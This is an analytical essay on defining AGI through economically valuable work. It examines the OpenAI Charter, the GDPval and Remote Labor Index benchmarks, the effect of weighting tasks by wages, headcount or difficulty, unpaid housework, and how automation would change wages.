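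The next two tests seem to be in the wrong order. AI models can now prove theorems that generations of professors failed to prove, so the intellectual content of most degrees is no longer the main obstacle. A robot that had to attend classes in person and work in a chemistry laboratory would still struggle, for the same reason that it struggles in a kitchen. Machines became able to do the intellectual work that students find hard before they could do the physical tasks that students hardly notice.

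The closest evidence on the coffee test comes from Helix 2.5, the model that made beds in 67 percent of its trials in unfamiliar homes. None of its three chores required the robot to search cupboards or work out how to use a strange appliance. Robots have made coffee on machines they had practised with, but that leaves out most of what Wozniak thought was difficult. Foresight Institute's *AI*, an essay from the time of the PR2, a research robot that went on sale in 2010, doubted that any existing robot could come close to passing. It predicted that robots would become usable within a decade and skilful within another. That would be about 2030, which now seems plausible.

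Muehlhauser did not have much confidence in his ranking, which he called an "apparent" order, and he gave examples of tests that had misled earlier researchers. In 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues thought that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. Muehlhauser also thought a researcher in the 1960s might have taken a self-driving car for a sign of AGI, without imagining that Google would map nearly every road in advance. A company could similarly prepare for the coffee test by recording thousands of kitchens, and its robot might then pass but still be unable to change a bin bag. Nilsson's long list of jobs is much harder to prepare for like this, and MIRI reports that Muehlhauser leaned towards it as a working definition.

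### What OpenAI's Charter leaves open

OpenAI's 2018 Charter also defines AGI by work, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Unlike Nilsson, OpenAI gave no list of jobs and no way to calculate a score. The wording has mattered commercially. Under an agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

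Such a panel would first need to know how to measure value. It could use what workers earn or what they produce, and the two can differ widely. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, reports that real estate and rental businesses account for 13.8 percent of US output, nearly twice the 7.6 percent from health care and social assistance. But the five best-paid groups of mostly digital workers in real estate earn about $62 billion a year in total, while the five in health care earn about $586 billion. Much of the output of real estate is rent, which goes to owners rather than workers. Neither measure includes unpaid housework, which most people would say has value.

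The panel would also have to choose which year's jobs to list. Around 1900, about 40 percent of American workers were in farming, and now fewer than 2 percent are. Machines do most of what those farm workers did, so they would score well on a list of jobs from 1900. A list of current jobs leaves out much of the work that machines have taken over. If the panel updated the list every year, a machine could improve steadily without scoring higher, even if automation had no effect on the pay for the remaining work.

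Whether the unit is a job or a task also matters. Suppose an economy has ten equally large jobs, each with ten equally large tasks, and a machine can do six tasks in every job. It can do 60 percent of the work but none of the jobs. A machine that could do six whole jobs and nothing else would also do 60 percent of the work, but employers could replace people with it far more easily. Radiology is closer to the first case, since reading images takes only about a third of a radiologist's time.

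Finally, "most" could mean anything from just over half to nearly all. CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AGI definition* quotes Patel as saying that the ultimate definition is a machine that can do about 98 percent of jobs at least as well, as fast and as cheaply as a person. For near-term debates he prefers 95 percent of white-collar work, because robotics is advancing more slowly. That threshold is practical for debates about office jobs, but it is an odd definition of general intelligence because it excludes physical work on the grounds that machines are bad at it.

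### How much work needs no physical skill

Andrej Karpathy made a similar complaint in his 2025 interview with Patel. He recalled that OpenAI originally thought of AGI as a system that could do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. People now routinely leave out physical work, which he called a major concession. He guessed that the remaining knowledge work, which people could do from home, was about 10 to 20 percent of the economy.

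The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman had already estimated this share in *How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?* (2020). They used O*NET surveys to rule out occupations whose workers, for example, spend much of their time outdoors or operate heavy equipment. By their count, people could do 37 percent of American jobs entirely from home, and those jobs paid 46 percent of all wages. Bureau of Labor Statistics data provide a rough check on the first figure, since they show that about 35 percent of employed Americans worked remotely in May 2020 because of the pandemic.

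Karpathy's guess therefore looks much too low as a share of jobs or wages, but more plausible as a share of output. If 46 percent of the $10.8 trillion wage bill goes to jobs that people can do from home, those jobs pay about $5 trillion, or roughly a sixth of a US economy of about $30 trillion. But wages for all other jobs are then only about a fifth of the economy, because output also includes profits, rents, taxes and workers' benefits. A fair comparison between physical and other work should measure both as shares of the same total, and total wages are the more natural choice.

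Counting tasks instead of whole jobs raises the share again. Anthropic found that physical tasks take up 46 percent of American working time, but people who couldn't work from home also work many of the hours in the other 54 percent. For example, an aide's conversation and paperwork count towards the 54 percent, but aides' jobs are not among Dingel and Neiman's 37 percent.

Suppose that "most" means more than half. The share of all work that a machine with no physical skill can do is

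share of work that isn't physical × fraction of that work the machine can do.

The table shows how good the machine would have to be.

| How to count the work | Share open to a machine with no physical skill | Fraction of that share it must do to reach half of all work |
|---|---:|---:|
| Jobs that people can do from home, by number of jobs | 37% | Impossible |
| The same jobs, by wages | 46% | Impossible |
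| Tasks that aren't physical, by working time | 54% | 93% |
| The same tasks, if they pay 45% more per hour | 63% | 79% |

The 45 percent in the last row comes from Dingel and Neiman's figures. If 37 percent of jobs earn 46 percent of wages, the average job in that group pays

(46 ÷ 37) ÷ (54 ÷ 63) ≈ 1.45

times as much as the average job outside it. Applying the same premium to Anthropic's hours probably overstates it, because an employer pays an aide the same for an hour of paperwork as for an hour of lifting. The true figure is likely to be somewhere between the last two rows.

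A machine that couldn't pick up a cup could therefore meet the Charter's definition, but only if the panel counted tasks rather than jobs and took "most" to mean a bare majority. If "most" meant 80 percent, the machine would fail by every measure in the table. The result could also change if the wage premium for jobs that people can do from home rose from 45 to just over 70 percent. Those jobs would then account for half of all wages, and a machine that could do all of them would reach the threshold without having improved.

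On the most generous reading, current language models are close to meeting the OpenAI Charter's definition of AGI. By Anthropic's figures, at least 8 percent of working time goes to non-physical tasks that language models can't do or help with, which leaves at most 46 percent that they can. That is just short of half of working hours, but about 54 percent of pay if those hours pay 45 percent more than physical ones. However, this reading counts helping a person as equal to outperforming one, and the Charter requires machines to outperform people with a high degree of autonomy.

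Some people at OpenAI think the company has already built AGI. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said AGI was here when the company launched that model in September. Astra is extraordinarily good at mathematics, but it can't clean a house, and neither it nor its successor did desk work to the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. The claim is hard to defend under the Charter's wording unless one counts only digital tasks and ignores how often someone has to correct the results.

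### How OpenAI chose the jobs in GDPval

GDPval measures how well AI models do economically valuable tasks on a computer. Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5 percent of US output. From each sector they chose the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages, except in retail, which had only four. Workers in these 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, roughly 28 percent of all US wages, so a model that could do all of these jobs completely would still do well under half of paid work, measured by wages.

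To decide which occupations were digital, the researchers asked GPT-4o to classify each O*NET task as digital or not. They gave more weight to tasks that workers do often, consider important or regard as relevant to their job. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60 percent of the weighted total. Suppose an aide's job consisted of lifting patients, washing them and writing up visits, all weighted equally. Only the writing would be digital, so at 33 percent the whole occupation would be excluded, including the paperwork that language models do well.

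The cut-off also lets in jobs that involve a lot of physical work. Registered nurses qualified, with a wage bill of $323 billion, the second largest on the list. Yet Dingel and Neiman did not think nurses could work from home, and Anthropic found that robots could do little of their physical work. GDPval tests models only on the digital part of a nurse's job, such as preparing documents, but the $3 trillion total includes everything nurses earn. The total therefore exaggerates how much paid work the benchmark represents.

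The first version of GDPval covers only self-contained work on a computer that ends in a digital product, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design drawing. It also leaves out tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people. The researchers hope to relax these restrictions in later versions. For now, the restrictions exclude many of the things that make office work hard for machines, and nearly all physical work.

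Choosing sectors by output has strange effects. GDPval leaves out teachers, because education isn't one of its nine sectors, but includes private detectives, who together earn $2.4 billion a year and whom OpenAI's method assigned to retail. Kan and colleagues, who made the rival benchmark GDPx, say that choosing fields by their share of output is a mistake. Their focus on lucrative fields makes sense for tracking the best models, but a panel deciding whether machines can do most paid work would also need to include dull jobs.

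OpenAI used wages to choose the occupations, but pay does not affect the score. The full benchmark has 30 tasks from each occupation, and the subset that OpenAI published and used for its main results has five from each. An ordinary average over tasks gives concierges, who together earn $1.8 billion a year, the same weight as general and operations managers, who earn $477 billion. Like Nilsson's test, such an average counts each job on the list equally, but OpenAI's list has no cleaners, dishwashers or home health aides.

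### What GDPval scores mean

People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote GDPval's tasks from their own work. Other experts in the same occupation then compared a model's result with a professional's, without being told which was which. In the first results, from 2025, they rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's 47.6 percent of the time. OpenAI reported 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83 percent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

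Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* compares more recent models using Elo ratings, which depend on how competitors do against each other. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866 points, and Claude Fable 5.2 had 1,830. A 36-point gap means that judges should prefer the leader's work in about 55 percent of comparisons, but even that small lead is uncertain because each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points. The ratings also don't measure how often either model does as well as a professional, which is what the Charter's definition would require.

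A model with a high win rate on GDPval may still be unable to take over the job. About 89 percent of GDPval's tasks came with clear and adequate instructions. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42 percent of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what it needed. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on GDPval to go along with practical usefulness. But they think its tasks are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI can automate whole professions.

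Experts also reviewed the tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the professional again, this time to judge how serious its failures were. They most often judged its work acceptable but weaker, and rated about 3 percent of the losses catastrophic, a category for harmful or dangerously wrong work, such as insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis. Since GPT-5 lost about 61 percent of the time, that is nearly 2 catastrophic results in every 100 tasks. The researchers did not rate the professionals' mistakes in the same way, so it's unclear how much worse this is than human error.

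The need to check the work takes away most of the apparent savings. A professional's work on an average task cost $361, against about $0.76 for GPT-5. But an expert's time to review the result cost $86, and if the review went badly, a person had to do the task from scratch. With a 39 percent chance of success, the expected cost is

$0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 ≈ $307,

a saving of about 15 percent rather than 99.8 percent. A better model would save more, and so would quicker checking.

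Nearly all of the $307 is the cost of people's time. If the professional and the reviewer earned a quarter as much, the total would fall to about $77, compared with $90 without the model, and the saving would still be about 15 percent. Low pay is therefore hardly a barrier to using software for digital work. It can make a robot uneconomic, because the robot's cost stays much the same whatever a person would earn. A definition that requires machines to be as cheap as people, like Patel's, is thus much harder to meet for cleaning than for data entry, even when the two jobs pay about the same.

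### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, uses projects that clients paid for rather than starting from a list of occupations. The researchers collected 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on the website Upwork. Each includes the client's instructions, the files the freelancer received and the finished work. People judge whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's version as at least as good as the freelancer's.

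The projects took professionals an average of 28.9 hours, with a median of 11.5. Like OpenAI, the researchers left out physical work, such as on-site photography. They also excluded tutoring and other work that involves dealing with the client, and jobs that require a team.

Clark's *Import AI 464* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 percent by July 2026, up from 2.5 percent for the best agent at the benchmark's launch in October 2025. That score covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). If Fable 5 had failed all the missing projects, its score would have been 14.6 percent. The Center for AI Safety now lists Fable 5 at 15.8 percent (38 of 240 projects), Opus 4.8 at 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 at 6.3 percent. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other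 two, because its tokens cost more.

The same model can perform very differently on the two benchmarks. GPT-5 won about 39 percent of its comparisons on GDPval but completed only 1.7 percent of the Remote Labor Index projects. The mixture of work explains the gap better than the greater length of the projects. Models did worse on GDPval tasks that took people longer, but within the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall as the human working time rose. Agents finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would have taken a person hours, yet failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. Many Remote Labor Index projects require an agent to judge how something looks or sounds, and agents often failed to notice faults in their own work. In one case, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was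 supposed to show was malformed.

Mazeika and colleagues also report how much the agents would have earned. Manus, the best agent at launch, completed 2.5 percent of the projects but would have earned only $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 percent, so its successes were mostly on cheap projects. Ranking the agents by dollars earned instead of projects completed also changes the order of some of the others.

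The prices allow a rough comparison between pay and machine difficulty within digital work. The average Remote Labor Index project cost $633 and took 28.9 hours, or about $22 an hour, slightly below the US median wage. The published GDPval tasks are worth $398 and take 9.5 hours on average, or about $42 an hour. GPT-5 did far better on GDPval, the better-paid set, and neither set requires physical skill.

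This is weak evidence that well-paid digital work is easier for machines. OpenAI calculated its task values from American wages, while many Upwork freelancers live in countries where pay is lower. The two groups of judges also applied different standards. Researchers could make a fairer comparison by asking American freelancers to quote a price for every task in both benchmarks, then checking whether price predicts machines' success among tasks of the same kind, such as spreadsheets or 3D models.

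## Ranking two machines by wages, headcount and difficulty

Counting dollars instead of projects changed the ranking of some agents on the Remote Labor Index, although they all did digital work. The choice of weights matters even more when one machine does desk work and another cleans rooms. If both do their jobs perfectly, the weights alone determine which one scores higher.

### The formula

A weighted score for a machine is

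S = Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ ÷ Σᵢ wᵢ,

where *i* stands for each task, *s* is the machine's success rate at the task, from 0 to 1, and *w* is the task's weight. In a wage-weighted measure, *w* is the total that people earn from doing the task. *The Iceberg Index* (2025) is a measure of this kind. It adds up the wage value of the tasks that AI systems can technically do.

Pay can also affect a ranking through the value assigned to each success. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) valued each successful GDPval task at the expert's hours multiplied by the median hourly wage for the occupation. They then averaged across occupations, weighting by each sector's output and employment but not by wages, so that high pay would not count twice. The model they studied most closely, GLM 5.2, succeeded most often at concierge and recreation work, but its engineering work was worth the most per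 task.

Wage statistics cover whole occupations, so analysts have to divide each occupation's weight among its tasks. How they divide it hardly matters on average. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.9995 between occupation scores that weighted tasks by importance and scores that did not. The choice can matter a little more for a single job. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) describes a British civil service vacancy whose exposure rose from 0.433 with equal weights to 0.493 with weights that strongly favoured the duties listed first.

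### Two machines and four occupations

Suppose machine A can do all the work of software developers and accountants, and machine B can do all the work of housekeeping cleaners and care aides. Each does its two jobs as well as people do and can do nothing else. In a test covering only these four occupations, a machine's score is its two occupations' share of the total weight.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) figures for May 2025 give these wage bills:

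A: $250.0 billion + $137.3 billion = $387.3 billion

B: $31.9 billion + $155.5 billion = $187.4 billion

A's wage-weighted score is therefore 387.3 ÷ (387.3 + 187.4) ≈ 67 percent, and B's is 33 percent.

Weighting jobs by difficulty requires a scale. Suppose every job gets one point, plus up to two for dexterity and up to two for how unpredictable the setting is. Developers and accountants might get no points for dexterity and one for unpredictability, for a total of two each. Cleaners and aides might get the maximum of five.

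| Weight | Total for A | Total for B | A's score | B's score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wage bill | $387.3 billion | $187.4 billion | 67% | 33% |
| Headcount | 3,137,390 jobs | 5,166,480 jobs | 38% | 62% |
| Each occupation once | 2 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Machine difficulty | 4 points | 10 points | 29% | 71% |

A leads by wage bill and B by headcount, and both results hold under different assumptions. Adding the country's 2.2 million janitors to B's work would raise its wage bill to $273 billion, still well short of A's. Allowing for part-time work would increase A's lead, since B's wage bill would be $144 billion if the average aide earned about $26,000 a year. In a test that covered all American jobs, both machines would score low, but A would still lead by wages, at 3.6 percent to 1.7 percent, and B by headcount, at 3.3 percent to 2.0 percent.

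The tie is less secure. The federal list of occupations separates home health aides from personal care aides, although the pay survey combines them. Counting them separately would put B ahead by three occupations to two. The Foresight Institute reproduces a sample of 22 jobs from Nilsson's employment test, and B wins on that sample too. It includes both of B's occupations but only one job close to A's work, computer programmer.

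B's lead on difficulty follows from the assumption that physical jobs are harder for machines. A designer could instead multiply each wage bill by the difficulty of the work. A's wage bill is about 2.07 times B's (387.3 ÷ 187.4), so B would lead only if each dollar of its work counted more than 2.07 times as much as a dollar of A's. On the scale above it counts 2.5 times as much, so B leads by 55 percent to 45.

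Such reversals also happen with real data. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) compares its own calibrated ratings of how exposed O*NET tasks are to language models with an older set. The calibrated ratings give a higher average across American workers when only tasks that a model can help with directly are counted, but the older ratings give a higher average when tasks that need extra software are included at a weight of 0.25 or more.

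### Adding unpaid housework

Wage bills and headcounts both leave out the cleaning people do in their own homes. *Accounting for Household Production in the National Accounts* (US Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2019) values this work at a replacement wage by multiplying the hours people spend on it by the pay of general-purpose domestic workers.

At the median cleaner's wage, the 49 billion hours a year that Americans spend on unpaid housework are worth about $840 billion. If B gets credit for this work, the wage-weighted scores become

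A: 387.3 ÷ (387.3 + 187.4 + 840) ≈ 27%

B: (187.4 + 840) ÷ (387.3 + 187.4 + 840) ≈ 73%.

An official estimate gives B an even larger lead. Bridgman (2026), in *Introducing Expanded Indicators in the U.S. Household Production Economic Statistics*, puts the value of housework in 2024 at $1,046 billion, including some of the value that household appliances provide. With that figure, B would score 76 percent. An hour of housework would only have to be worth just over $4 for B to overtake A.

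Machine A should get credit for unpaid work too, since it could presumably do a household's accounts. People spend an average of 0.17 hours a day on household management, which includes paperwork, or about 17 billion hours a year in total, according to BLS's *American Time Use Survey* (2026). At a cleaner's wage, those hours would be worth $286 billion, and B would still lead by 60 percent to 40. At an accountant's median wage of $40.23 an hour, they would be worth $674 billion, and A would move slightly ahead.

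An accountant's wage is too high, because household management also includes tasks like planning a party. B could also look after disabled and elderly relatives, which Bridgman values at $155 billion, and that would be enough to restore its lead. Still, the choice of replacement wage can affect a ranking when both machines do unpaid work, and it greatly affects the totals. *Unseen Efforts* (2026) values unpaid care of children and elderly people in the US at $1 trillion a year, but at more than $2.4 trillion if it uses higher wages.

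Bridgman's estimates for all household production, including cooking, shopping and child care, add up to about $5.6 trillion, which is about half of all the wages American employers pay. BEA's *Expanded Indicators in U.S. Household Production Statistics* reports that household production would make up 16 percent of GDP if GDP included it.

### Rising scores and narrow machines

A machine can lack the skills that are hardest for machines and still get a high wage-weighted score, but only if those skills are not the best paid.

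Suppose that a new machine can do 20 percent of the work in A's two occupations and 10 percent of the work in B's. A year later, it can do 80 percent of the office work but has not improved at cleaning or care. Leaving out unpaid work, its wage-weighted score rises from

0.674 × 0.2 + 0.326 × 0.1 ≈ 17%

to

0.674 × 0.8 + 0.326 × 0.1 ≈ 57%.

By headcount, the machine's score rises only from 14 to 36 percent. When the work in the test is weighted by wages, the machine can now do more than half of it, which might count as "most" under a definition like the OpenAI Charter's, even though it still can't do nine-tenths of a cleaner's job.

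Wage weights also affect which skills a company would try to improve. A one-percentage-point improvement at software development raises a machine's score nearly eight times as much as the same improvement at house cleaning. Software development also has plentiful data and automatic tests, so a company that wanted a higher score would have two reasons to start there.

Suppose machine C can do half of the tasks in each of the four occupations. It scores 50 percent under any weighting, so it ranks below A on the wage-weighted measure. But C has a broader range of skills than A. It can write some programs, keep some accounts, make beds and help clients, while A has no physical skills.

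B also beats C when the weights are based on headcount, scoring 62 percent. This happens because an average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, which Fourati (2025) calls compensability in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. Wage weights make the problem worse for current AI because they favour office work, where it is already strongest.

### The case for wage weights

A wage-weighted score is meant to measure economic effect. For estimating how much of today's payroll goes to work that machines could do, A matters more than B, because employers spend twice as much on A's occupations. Ranking the two by headcount or by any measure of difficulty would give the wrong answer to that question.

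Pay is also the best available sign of what people want done. People can say in a survey that clean rooms are important without spending anything, but an employer who hires a cleaner gives up money that could have bought something else. An employer who pays a developer $148,100 a year presumably expects the work to be worth at least that much. The government also publishes wage data every year, so a company can't easily choose weights that favor its own machine.

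Wages still leave out some of what people want, because they depend on what people can afford. A disabled person who needs an aide but can't pay for one adds nothing to the wage bill. Wages also reflect what one more worker is worth to an employer, rather than what all the workers are worth together. A hospital might run almost as well with one fewer cleaner, but it could not stay open with none. B could do the work of every cleaner, so their $32 billion wage bill may greatly understate what B would be worth. Wages in A's occupations may understate A's worth in the same way, so it is hard to know which machine this favours.

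Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues would not count A's narrowness against it. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), they argue that human intelligence is itself specialised and that specialised machines will usually outperform general ones. They see no reason why the AI that predicts how proteins fold should also fold laundry. They would judge a system by how quickly it learns useful new tasks. They mention economic value and social agreement as possible ways to decide which tasks are useful, but they have not settled the question, so their proposal needs weights too.

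Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that doing economically valuable work does not make a machine general, because such work is only a subset of possible tasks. This is the strongest objection to using wage weights to define AGI, though it does not apply to using them in economic forecasts. A's score of 67 percent is a sensible estimate of how much of the four occupations' payroll A could replace, but a poor measure of how general A is.

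### Where difficulty weights come from

Difficulty weights would give more credit for skills that machines lack, but a designer needs a way to set them. The obvious way is to use machines' failure rates, which makes the score circular. Suppose A is the only machine in existence and each occupation's weight is A's failure rate. Software development and accounting get a weight of 0, and cleaning and care get a weight of 1. When B arrives, it scores 100 percent and A scores 0. If B had come first, the scores would have been reversed.

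Averaging the failures of many machines would make this less extreme. But a machine would still get less credit for a skill just because other machines had it too.

Such weights would also change quickly. If the weight for FrontierMath Tier 4 had been the best model's failure rate, it would have fallen about 40-fold between July 2025 and September 2026, from 0.95 to 0.024. A model that was good at mathematics would have lost nearly all its credit for that skill without getting any worse at it.

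Schaal's exposure index doesn't use machines' current failures. Subtracting its scores from 2, the maximum, gives difficulty weights. An imaginary programming job with an exposure of 1.42 gets a weight of 0.58, and making a bed, with an exposure of about 0.5, gets about 1.5.

These weights also depend on current technology, though less directly. One of Schaal's four factors is how much digital data exists for a task, and robot companies are now recording large amounts of housework. The theory behind the index also began as an attempt to explain which tasks machines did badly. The dexterity and openness points used to compare A and B share this weakness, because they come from jobs where machines had already succeeded or failed.

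Measuring how hard tasks are for people would avoid this circularity, but it would bring back much of the original problem. Weights based on years of training, for example, would favour developers and accountants over cleaners and aides, as pay does.

A more practical answer is to publish the weights before testing any machines and then keep them fixed, as statisticians do with the basket of goods in some price indexes. A machine's score would then change only if the machine did. But the weights would go out of date. Weights fixed in early 2025 would still count research mathematics among the hardest things a machine could do.

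### Profiles, minimum scores and hours

A profile scores each kind of work separately, so the different kinds don't have to be weighted against each other. The table gives each of the three machines one score for office work (software development and accounting) and one for hands-on work (cleaning and care).

| | A | B | C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Office work | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Hands-on work | 0% | 100% | 50% |
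| Wage-weighted score | 67% | 33% | 50% |
| Minimum score | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The first two rows show that A has no physical skill, which its wage-weighted score of 67 percent doesn't show. But a profile doesn't rank the machines, since each one here is either better than the others at something or more balanced. An expert panel deciding whether a company had built AGI would still need a rule for combining the scores. Someone also has to choose the categories. This table counts an aide's paperwork as hands-on work, although a language model could do it. More categories would solve that problem but make the profile harder to read.

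One possible rule is a minimum score, which rates a machine by its weakest kind of work, so C comes first and A and B tie at zero. This fits the ordinary meaning of "general" well, but it doesn't reflect most progress. A machine that started with no skills and learned both of A's occupations would still score zero. Fourati considers a strict minimum impractical for this reason.

Fourati's alternative uses a family of averages,

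Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p),

where *s* is the machine's score in each of *n* areas. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of *p* give weak areas more influence. A machine that scores 90 percent at office work and 10 percent at hands-on work would get 50 percent from the ordinary average, 30 percent from the geometric mean (the limit as *p* approaches 0) and 18 percent when *p* is −1. Its minimum score would be 10 percent.

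Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. When he applied this to an earlier test that scored AI models on ten cognitive abilities, GPT-5's overall score fell from 58 to 24 percent. GPT-5 scored zero at storing long-term memories, and a single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 percent. Using one hundredth instead would have given about 40 percent.

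Strict averages and minimums also detect weaknesses only in the areas they cover. None of the ten abilities involves moving or handling objects, so a machine could get full marks on all of them and still be unable to make a bed.

Another option is to require a pass mark in every kind of work, but the result may then depend heavily on where the designer sets that mark. *Working with AI* (2025) is an extreme example. It matched people's conversations with a chatbot to their job tasks and calculated what share of workers had at least half of their tasks represented. Almost none did if a task needed 1 percent of all chat activity to count, but almost all did if it needed only 0.01 percent.

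Counting hours instead of pay still gives each machine a single score, but well-paid work no longer counts for more. If everyone worked full-time, the people in A's occupations would work 6.5 billion hours a year and those in B's 10.7 billion. Many aides work part-time, and annual earnings of $26,000 would suggest that they average about 72 percent of full-time hours. B's total would then fall to about 8.2 billion hours, which would still be 56 percent of the combined hours.

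Weighting by hours can also include unpaid work without choosing a replacement wage. Americans aged 15 and over average 3.03 hours a day at work and 1.99 hours on household activities, according to the BLS time-use survey. If a test covered only these two activities, household work would get about 40 percent of the weight.

Counting hours has the disadvantage of treating an hour of surgery the same as an hour of vacuuming, however much more patients would pay for the surgery. It also gives extra weight to inefficient work. If half the households that wash dishes by hand bought dishwashers, washing up would count for less, even though people would want clean plates as much as before.

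## How wages would change once machines do the work

A machine's score on a measure weighted by current wages can fall even if the machine gets no worse. When a machine does a task cheaply, employers pay people less to do it, so the task counts for less in the score.

### The same machine at old and new wages

Machine A, which can do all the work of software developers and accountants, scored 67 percent at May 2025 wages on a test of four occupations. Machine B, which can do all the work of housekeeping cleaners and care aides, scored 33 percent. Suppose that employers use A so widely that half the developers and accountants leave for other occupations and the rest earn half as much. People's total pay for A's work then falls to a quarter, from $387.3 billion to $96.8 billion. If pay for B's work stays at $187.4 billion, the scores at current wages are

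A: 96.8 ÷ (96.8 + 187.4) ≈ 34%

B: 187.4 ÷ (96.8 + 187.4) ≈ 66%.

If A replaced every developer and accountant, its score at current wages would fall to zero. This would reverse the ranking, although both machines could still do the same things as before. At May 2025 wages, A would still score 67 percent.

Statisticians who measure economic growth often deal with changing prices by chaining, or valuing each year's growth at roughly that year's prices and linking the years together. This works badly for a capability score because the total can exceed 100 percent. A machine that learned A's work at the old wages and then B's work at the new ones would gain 67 points and then 66, for a total of 133 percent. A score at fixed wages can at least be read clearly as the share of the base year's payroll that went to work the machine can do.

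Total spending on a task, including spending on machines, can stay the same or rise when the task gets cheaper. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) weights tasks by their share of spending in 2024 and then lets the shares change. If a task's cost falls to a fraction *c* of its old level, its share is multiplied by *c* to the power (1 − σ), and all the shares are rescaled to add up to 100 percent. The number σ measures how readily buyers switch to whatever has become cheaper.

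Suppose office work takes 60 percent of spending and its cost falls to a quarter. With σ at 0.5, the value that Korinek and colleagues use, its new share is

60 × 0.25^0.5 ÷ (60 × 0.25^0.5 + 40) = 30 ÷ 70 ≈ 43%.

If the elasticity of substitution, σ, were 2, the automated work's share of spending would rise to 86 percent, because buyers would want so much more of it. Published estimates of σ range from below 1 to above 1. The people who used to do the work could lose their pay whether σ is above or below 1.

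Korinek and colleagues, who wrote the paper for Anthropic's research institute, apply this approach to three scenarios for 2030, without saying how likely each one is. In these scenarios, AI takes over some tasks in "cognitive" occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office jobs, but doesn't directly affect others, such as cleaning, personal care and construction. As office work gets cheaper, the economy grows and demand for workers in the other occupations rises, which raises their pay.

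| Scenario for 2030 | Pay in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | Pay in other jobs, compared with no AI | Cognitive jobs' share of all wages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No AI | | | 62% |
| Modest change | +0.4% | +1.1% | 62% |
| Substantial change | −0.3% | +5.9% | 59% |
| Extreme change | −11.5% | +33.6% | 43% |

The last column is calculated from the paper's wage totals and its assumption that both groups start with the same average wage. In the extreme scenario, a machine that could do all cognitive work and nothing else would score 62 percent at the old wages and 43 percent at the new ones. If AGI is defined as a machine that can do most paid work, this machine would qualify at the old wages but not at the new ones.

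Even in that scenario, cleaning would not become well paid. Applying the changes to May 2025 wages gives about $58 an hour for the median developer and $23 for the median cleaner. The developer would earn 2.5 times as much as the cleaner, down from 3.8 times. This calculation is rough because the model gives everyone in a group the same wage and leaves out advances in robotics, which could hold down cleaners' pay.

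### Farm work since 1800

Such weights can change greatly over time, as they have for farming. About three-quarters of American workers farmed in 1800. If each kind of work is weighted by its share of workers, a machine that could do all farm work would score about 75 percent with the 1800 shares but under 2 percent with today's.

Wages would be a poor way to weight the work of 1800. Many farmers worked their own land, and enslaved people received no wages at all, so a wage-weighted measure would have missed most farming, the country's main occupation.

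Machinery, fertiliser and better seeds allowed each farmer to produce far more, but people didn't want to eat proportionally more. American families spent more than two-fifths of their budgets on food around 1900 and spend about an eighth today. We would expect this fall if σ is below 1. Most of the workers no longer needed on farms moved to factories, shops and offices.

Machines harvest nearly all American wheat, but people still pick most strawberries, which are soft and easy to miss under the leaves. Strawberry picking is among the hardest farm tasks to automate, yet pickers earn well below the US median because many other people can do the work.

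### Wages tied to the cost of computing

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo asks what would happen to pay if machines could do strawberry picking and everything else. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work at some finite computing cost, and that the supply of computing will grow without limit. In his model,

amount of a task done = hours of human work + (computing used ÷ α),

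where α is the computing needed to replace one hour of a person's work. For physical tasks, he counts the energy that machines use along with their computing. He treats the value of a human touch as a reason for α to be higher, not as something machines can never replace.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without either more of it or an unlimited rise in its value. Producing energy and delivering goods are possible examples. He calls other work supplementary and suggests it might include hospitality and the arts. Machines eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people did it, their limited numbers would hold back growth while computing kept expanding.

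Once machines share a task with people, a worker is worth the computing that they save. The wage becomes

value of a unit of computing × α for the hardest task the worker does,

where "hardest" means needing the most computing. Suppose a unit of computing is worth $1. If replacing an hour of programming takes 10 units and replacing an hour of cleaning takes 40, programmers earn $10 an hour and cleaners earn $40.

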